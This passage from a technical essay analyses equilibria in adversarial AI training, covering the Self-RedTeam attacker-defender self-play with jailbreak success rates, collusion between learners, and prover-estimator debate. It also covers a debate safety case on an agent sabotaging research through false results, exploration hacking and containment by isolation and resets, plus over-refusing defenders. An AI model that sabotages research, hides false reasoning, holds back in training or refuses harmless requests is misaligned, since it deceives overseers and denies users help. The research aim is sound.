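The runs must have the same length and measurement schedule, since a longer run has more chances to reach an extreme. They must also include the failures. If an engineer discards runs that went badly, or tries ten settings and keeps the calmest, the remaining runs understate the risk. Cutting one long run into 20 pieces is not a substitute for 20 separate runs, because neighbouring pieces resemble each other and the learners may behave differently later in training.

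### When the game or the settings change

Most theoretical bounds for non-convex networks apply only while the learners stay near a particular fixed point, as do Fiez and Ratliff's convergence results. *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes* (2026) gives a test that guarantees learners converge from some region around an equilibrium, but it doesn't give the size of the region or the speed of convergence.

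The table for the damped game shows how much the size of the region can matter. Suppose the game changes beyond a distance of 1, so learners who go further never return. With steps of 0.05, the learners would spend 5 percent of their time beyond that distance if the game did not change, so noise would soon carry them out. With steps of 0.01, they would probably stay inside for any run of realistic length. An engineer who does not know the size of the region cannot tell which case applies, so a local bound can only limit the swings until the learners leave the region.

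Changing a training setting can also invalidate a bound. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* shows that smaller momentum lets learners converge over a wider range of step sizes, the reverse of what happens in ordinary minimisation. In the damped game with $\mu=0.1$ and simultaneous updates, adding momentum of 0.9 lowers the largest stable step size from 0.198 to about 0.001. This momentum multiplies the effective step size by about ten, which explains only part of the 190-fold reduction. Learners that typically stayed within 0.58 of the equilibrium at a step size of 0.05 would diverge once this momentum was added.

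Past runs at the old setting would not reveal this in advance. The repeated-runs bound can account for changes in settings only if the past runs varied them in the same way as future runs will. After a change to a new base model or a stronger attacker, the count of runs normally has to start again.

Drift is harder to avoid, because the game may change as the learners acquire new skills. Suppose the equilibrium of the damped game moves steadily by 0.001 per step. With step size $h$, the learners trail it by about $0.001/h$. At a step size of 0.05, the lag is 0.02, which is negligible compared with the noise. At 0.001, the noise alone would keep the typical distance at 0.07, but the lag is about 1. A step size of 0.01 does better than either, with a typical distance of about 0.25 from noise and lag combined. Reducing the step size to shrink the swings can therefore leave the learners further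 from the current equilibrium, even as their score curves become smoother.

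## What a stable equilibrium guarantees

When two learners settle, or keep oscillating near an equilibrium, a developer still needs to know how the resulting model will behave. For safety training, the most direct answer is a theorem in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. Liu, Jiang and colleagues present Self-RedTeam, which trains one model as both attacker and defender. They prove that if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe according to the reward model that scores the exchanges.

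### Why the defender is safe at equilibrium

The theorem applies to a simplified game in which the attacker writes a prompt and the defender answers it. An unsafe answer earns the defender −1, and a safe one earns between 0 and 1 depending on its quality. A refusal counts as safe but unhelpful, so it earns 0. The attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's.

Let $v$ be the defender's average reward at equilibrium, and $R(y)$ its expected reward on a particular prompt $y$. The defender could earn 0 by refusing everything. At equilibrium it cannot gain by changing alone, so $v$ must be at least 0. The attacker could send $y$ every time and hold the defender to $R(y)$. It cannot gain by changing alone either, so $R(y)$ must be at least $v$. Therefore

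$$R(y) \ge v \ge 0 \quad\text{for every prompt } y.$$

If the defender always gives the same answer to $y$, that answer earns at least 0 and is safe.

However, language models usually sample their answers, and then the proof only bounds the average value of those answers. Suppose that the only safe reply to a request for malware is a refusal, worth 0, while a question about household chemicals has a safe, helpful answer worth 1 and a dangerous one worth -1. The attacker always asks for malware, and the defender always refuses. If asked about chemicals, the defender would give the safe answer half the time and the dangerous one half the time, for an average of 0. The attacker therefore has no reason to switch to chemicals, and the defender can't raise its score by improving an answer it never gives. This makes the pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium, despite the dangerous answers the defender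 would give about chemicals.

A defender that refuses every prompt, including harmless ones, is also at equilibrium against this attacker. The theorem therefore allows a useless defender.

### A weaker guarantee for learners that keep moving

The same argument works when the learners are only near an equilibrium. Let $g$ be their duality gap, the total that both sides could gain by switching to best responses. In this game it equals the highest reward any defender could earn against the current attacker, minus the current defender's reward on its worst prompt. Refusal makes the highest reward at least 0, so

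$$R(y) \ge -g \quad\text{for every prompt } y.$$

To turn this into a limit on unsafe answers, let $u$ be the share of answers to $y$ that are unsafe and $m$ the average reward of the safe ones. Then $-u + m(1-u) \ge -g$, which gives

$$u \le \frac{m+g}{1+m}.$$

With a gap of 0.1, the bound is 10 percent on prompts where safe answers earn 0 and 55 percent on prompts where they earn 1. With a gap of 1 or more, the bound guarantees nothing.

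If the gap stays below 0.1 throughout an oscillation, every defender saved during it has this guarantee. Small swings in the score do not ensure this, because the gap can be large even when the score is at its equilibrium value, as in the six-round example. A developer who deploys a random mixture of saved defenders needs only the time averages to have a small gap.

### The game that Self-RedTeam plays

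Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 26,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Half of the prompts went straight to the defender, and the attacker rewrote the rest to make harmful requests look innocent or harmless ones look suspicious. Both roles reasoned privately before writing. WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, judged whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.

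The defender gains $r_h$ for a harmless response and loses $r_h$ for a harmful one. It also gains $r_r$ for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses $r_r$ for the reverse. Since a refusal counts as a harmless response, it earns $r_h + r_r$ on a harmful prompt and $r_h - r_r$ on a harmless one, instead of the zero it earns in the theorem.

This difference strengthens the guarantee. The defender can get the maximum reward, $r_h + r_r$, on every prompt by refusing the harmful ones and answering the others harmlessly. If the attacker can send any prompt, an equilibrium defender must therefore get the maximum on all of them, which rules out occasional unsafe answers and needless refusals. Near equilibrium, an unsafe answer lowers the defender's reward by at least $2r_h$, so the share of unsafe answers to any prompt is at most $g/(2r_h)$. But this argument assumes that some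 defender can distinguish harmful from harmless prompts exactly as WildGuard does.

The training also rewards both roles for following a format and rewards the attacker for preserving the intent of the original (seed) prompt. These rewards are not zero-sum, but Liu and colleagues treat them as approximations to rules that each player must obey. If the penalties for breaking the rules are large enough, they argue, the game approaches a zero-sum game between players restricted to those rules, and the theorem then covers every attacker that obeys them.

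That repair works at an exact equilibrium but greatly weakens the gap-based guarantee. An attacker that must stay close to its seed cannot send the same prompt every time. If the rules allow a prompt only for seeds that make up a share $w$ of the attacker's turns, the theorem's bound on that prompt weakens from $-g$ to $-g/w$. With a gap of 0.01 averaged over Self-RedTeam's 13,000 seeds, a defender could still always give unsafe answers to some prompt for each of 130 seeds.

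Sharing one set of weights creates a different problem, because the weights can stop changing while both roles still have plenty to gain. Suppose that a single number $w$ serves as both $x$ and $y$ in the $xy$ game. The role trained to lower the product pushes $w$ by $-w$, and the role trained to raise it pushes $w$ by $+w$. The pushes cancel, so every value of $w$ is a fixed point, although only zero is a Nash equilibrium. If both numbers must lie between −1 and 1, the gap at $w = 0.5$ is 1. A language model can separate its roles much better, because it has billions of weights and receives different instructions for each role, but the problem can still occur.

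The guarantee also depends on the judge. If WildGuard labels a kind of harmful answer as harmless, the defender isn't penalized for giving it and the attacker isn't rewarded for eliciting it, so an equilibrium can preserve the mistake. Liu and colleagues give good evidence that their measured improvements are not just a result of WildGuard's quirks. Training with Qwen3Guard as the judge improved 8 of 11 benchmark results compared with training on WildGuard's labels, and the adaptive attacks described below used other judges. However, different judges may share some mistakes.

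### Attacks that still succeeded

The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for the three Qwen2.5 models before and after training. WildJailbreak is a fixed set of disguised harmful requests. PAIR and AutoDAN adapt a single prompt to the model, while X-Teaming spreads its attack over three turns of conversation.

| Model | WildJailbreak | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
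| 3 billion parameters | 86.6 → 53.9 | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 | 88 → 62 |
| 7 billion | 86.4 → 48.9 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 | 88 → 80 |
| 14 billion | 74.2 → 37.2 | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 | 76 → 66 |

Every rate fell, but the defenders were far from the theorem's equilibrium. On WildJailbreak, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to nearly half of the prompts. The models answered without random sampling, so a prompt that drew a harmful answer once should do so again. One such prompt caps the defender's worst-case reward at −1, so the gap in the theorem's game is at least 1.

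Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach, but they take the defender's rate of harmless answers, which stabilised near 100 percent during training, as a sign that training was approaching the safe region. This is weak evidence, because a defender trained only on fixed attacks also reached a nearly perfect rate, which they attribute to overfitting. The learning rate had also fallen to about a third of its initial value when training stopped at 200 steps, so smaller updates may explain some of the levelling off.

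Training a new attacker against the frozen defender would be a better test, although it gives only a lower bound on the gap.

The benefit of training against a learning attacker varied between tests. In models with 14 billion parameters, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 37.2 percent of the time after co-evolution, compared with 50.5 percent after training on fixed attacks. On the DAN prompts, the rates were nearly equal, at 10.6 and 10.4 percent. Both methods also included training on ordinary helpful answers.

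Models that resisted most attacks sometimes also refused many harmless requests. When Llama 3.1 8B trained by self-play without private reasoning, only 2.4 percent of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, but the model answered just 52.8 percent of harmless requests written to look like attacks. The original model had answered 98.4 percent. A version trained with private reasoning and also trained to give helpful answers answered 93.6 percent, but 21.4 percent of attacks on it succeeded.

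### Stable but mediocre

Researchers who evolve competing programs have a name for a run that settles on poor behaviour: a mediocre stable state. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) credits Ficici and Pollack (1998) with identifying a stable equilibrium in which both sides stop innovating. Such a state can be a genuine Nash equilibrium. For example, suppose a setter chooses between easy and hard problems, and a solver chooses between a shortcut and a general method. Each cell gives the setter's payoff and then the solver's:

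| | Shortcut | General method |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 1, 1 | 1, 0.8 |
| Hard problems | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both sides do best when the setter writes hard problems and the solver uses the general method. But if the setter writes only easy problems, the solver earns more from the shortcut, and if the solver knows only the shortcut, the setter earns nothing from hard problems. Neither side then gains by changing alone. PopuLoRA's single-adapter baseline had different payoffs but a similar outcome. It mostly set itself problems it could already solve.

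In this game, a small intervention is enough to escape the equilibrium. The general method becomes worthwhile for the solver once more than one problem in 11 is hard. If the developer makes a tenth of the problems hard, the solver starts to learn the general method, and once it uses that method more than half the time, the setter also does better by posing hard problems. Mixing some cooperation into the competition can also help in other settings. According to *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination*, Moran and Pollack (2019) found that such a mixture can make complexity grow more.

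All Nash equilibria of an exactly zero-sum game give each side the same payoff, so the game has no worse equilibrium of this kind. Learners can still get stuck at an equilibrium that is only local, or at one where the payoff omits something the developer wanted, as with the defender that refuses everything.

When payoffs are not opposed, both learners may also profit from going easy on each other. Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, model a learning system as a game among a performer, an infiltrator and an evaluator, and attribute some failures of learning to collusive equilibria between them. Economists study the same problem in markets, where companies can all produce less to raise prices. Possnig (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, shows that the policies reinforcement learning algorithms learn in the long run correspond to stable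 points of a differential equation. He gives exact conditions under which the algorithms fail to learn the competitive Nash equilibrium. These conditions concern the information the algorithms base their actions on, so what each learner can observe may determine whether they collude.

Collusion can also appear long after the scores seem to have settled. *From Imitation to Collusion* describes a market experiment in which people chose production levels for 1,200 periods. They became highly competitive within 50 periods, but after 100 periods production began to fall and eventually reached clearly collusive levels. Human players are only an analogy for language models, but the experiment is a good reason not to treat an early plateau as the final state.

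A perfectly competitive equilibrium can also be poor if its payoff measures the wrong thing. At the equilibrium of preference training, the model wins at least half of its comparisons against any other model. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) points out that such a model may always give the answer that a majority prefers. Suppose that 51 percent of users prefer answer A and 49 percent prefer B. The equilibrium model always answers A, so the minority never sees B, even if users are offered ten samples. If a model gave each answer half the time and offered two samples, they would include a given user's favourite 75 percent of the time. Cai and Zheng propose a game with $k+1$ players whose symmetric equilibria keep the model's answers varied. When users choose from $k$ samples, the model wins at least $k/(k+1)$ of comparisons with any model that offers one answer, and no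 method can guarantee more.

### Equilibrium in debate

Debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems argue about an answer, and a person judges only a small part of the argument. The method relies on equilibrium because its designers choose the rules so that debaters give correct answers when each plays a best response to the other.

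A dishonest debater can defeat simple rules by hiding a false step where neither side can find it. For example, the debate might be about a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is impractical. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but not which.

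*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. A prover, Alice, answers the question and breaks her argument into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice then chooses a subclaim, predicts whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. This repeats for several rounds, and human judgement settles the last round. Alice earns more when Bob's error is large and she has predicted its direction correctly. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob is wrong by only 10 percentage points, so hiding the false subclaim earns her little.

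The equilibrium here is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice first commits to a strategy and Bob then plays his best response. In this zero-sum game, it is the global minimax point described earlier.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a number $\rho$ to measure how easily small errors about subclaims can overturn the conclusion. They call this property stability, but it has nothing to do with whether training settles. For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives $\rho = 4$. With $d$ levels of subclaims, an honest Alice can earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on suitable questions, whatever Bob does. If a share $\gamma$ of her answers is wrong, a suitable Bob can hold her average payoff to

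$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. Now suppose that neither side can gain more than $\alpha$ by changing its strategy. Comparing Alice's payoff with what she could earn honestly gives

$$\gamma \le 2\varepsilon + (\eta+2\alpha)\rho^{d+1}.$$

The share of questions on which Alice cannot answer all the subclaims is at most $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$, and so is the share on which small errors matter too much. If $\eta$ equals this bound and $\alpha$ is below it, a fraction of less than $5\varepsilon$ of Alice's answers are wrong.

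These requirements are very strict. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels of subclaims, keeping errors below 5 percent requires that neither side could gain more than about 0.00004 by changing its strategy, while the reward in the last round alone can reach 1. Each kind of unsuitable question may make up at most one in 25,600 questions. The limit on Bob's size also contains the factor $1/\eta^2$, which is about 650 million here. These conditions are sufficient, and training might do better in practice, but the theorem gives no reason to expect correct answers from a looser approximation to equilibrium.

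Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that Alice's average payoff shows whether training has succeeded. This works only if Bob is close to his best response, because even a dishonest Alice can get a high payoff against a weak Bob. They therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update of Alice, which gives Bob the kind of speed advantage that makes local minimax points attract training. The guarantee covers only the average over questions, so any particular answer may still be wrong. The July 2026 version corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, whose definition of $\rho$ did not work.

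### From a theorem to a safety case

A safety case sets out, with evidence, why people should expect a system to be safe where it will be used. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what such an argument would need if an AI company used a debate-trained agent for its own research. The main danger they consider is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. Their argument makes four claims:

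1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent rarely gives wrong answers.
3. Continued training keeps errors rare while the agent is in use.
4. A small number of errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Prover–estimator debate is meant to support the second claim. The first is much harder to establish. Diminishing returns from training and reasonable-looking outputs are evidence of a local equilibrium, but the argument needs a global one. Training may have stopped at a poor local solution, and Buhl and colleagues have no good evidence against this. The models may also be exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them.

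One proposed test freezes Alice and trains Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that she was not holding back. But the test measures only what Bob can find with further training. If Bob also avoids the strongest objections, Alice's reward could stay high even though those objections would defeat her.

The fourth claim is needed because the equilibrium tolerates some errors. If 1 percent of an agent's 10,000 actions are bad, the developer must assume that those 100 could be the most harmful ones available. Buhl and colleagues would limit the damage by running the agent in an isolated data centre and resetting it regularly. They conclude that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

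*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases for mostly using them to justify finished systems, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Buhl and colleagues' continued training partly answers this criticism. But evidence of equilibrium cannot reveal a hazard that the designers left out of the game, because an equilibrium is a property of the game they chose.

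### Whether learners should settle

Equilibrium is worth seeking in safety training because the theorems limit what the worst prompt can do only when the duality gap is small. A defender in the middle of a large oscillation may have a serious weakness that its current attacker has not found. Training must also stay at the equilibrium after reaching it, and some methods fail to do so. Benford and Lehre developed a way to prove when a coevolutionary algorithm will reliably keep a Nash equilibrium it has found.

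Researchers who favour continued change want learners that never run out of new and suitably difficult problems. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm with this aim, which invents challenges, solves them, and can move a solution from one challenge to another to escape a dead end. A setter and solver that have settled on familiar problems no longer produce new ones, however stable their scores are.

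Opponents that merely change over time may not lead to overall improvement either, as *The challenge of accurate evaluation* warns and as happens in run B. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) says that systems designed to keep inventing also have their own safety problems.

The two aims conflict less if developers change the game instead of preserving oscillation within it. Even a perfect equilibrium in Self-RedTeam's game would not cover X-Teaming's multi-turn attacks, because the attacker in Self-RedTeam's game writes only one prompt. If the developer adds multi-turn attacks, the old equilibrium may disappear and the defender has to train again. Until the gap in the larger game is small, nothing guarantees that the new defender is safer on single prompts than the old one. The developer could keep the old defender in service while a copy trains, and replace it only after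 testing both against newly trained attackers of each kind. In problem-setting, the goal is new skills rather than a worst-case guarantee, so there is less reason to wait for the learners to settle.
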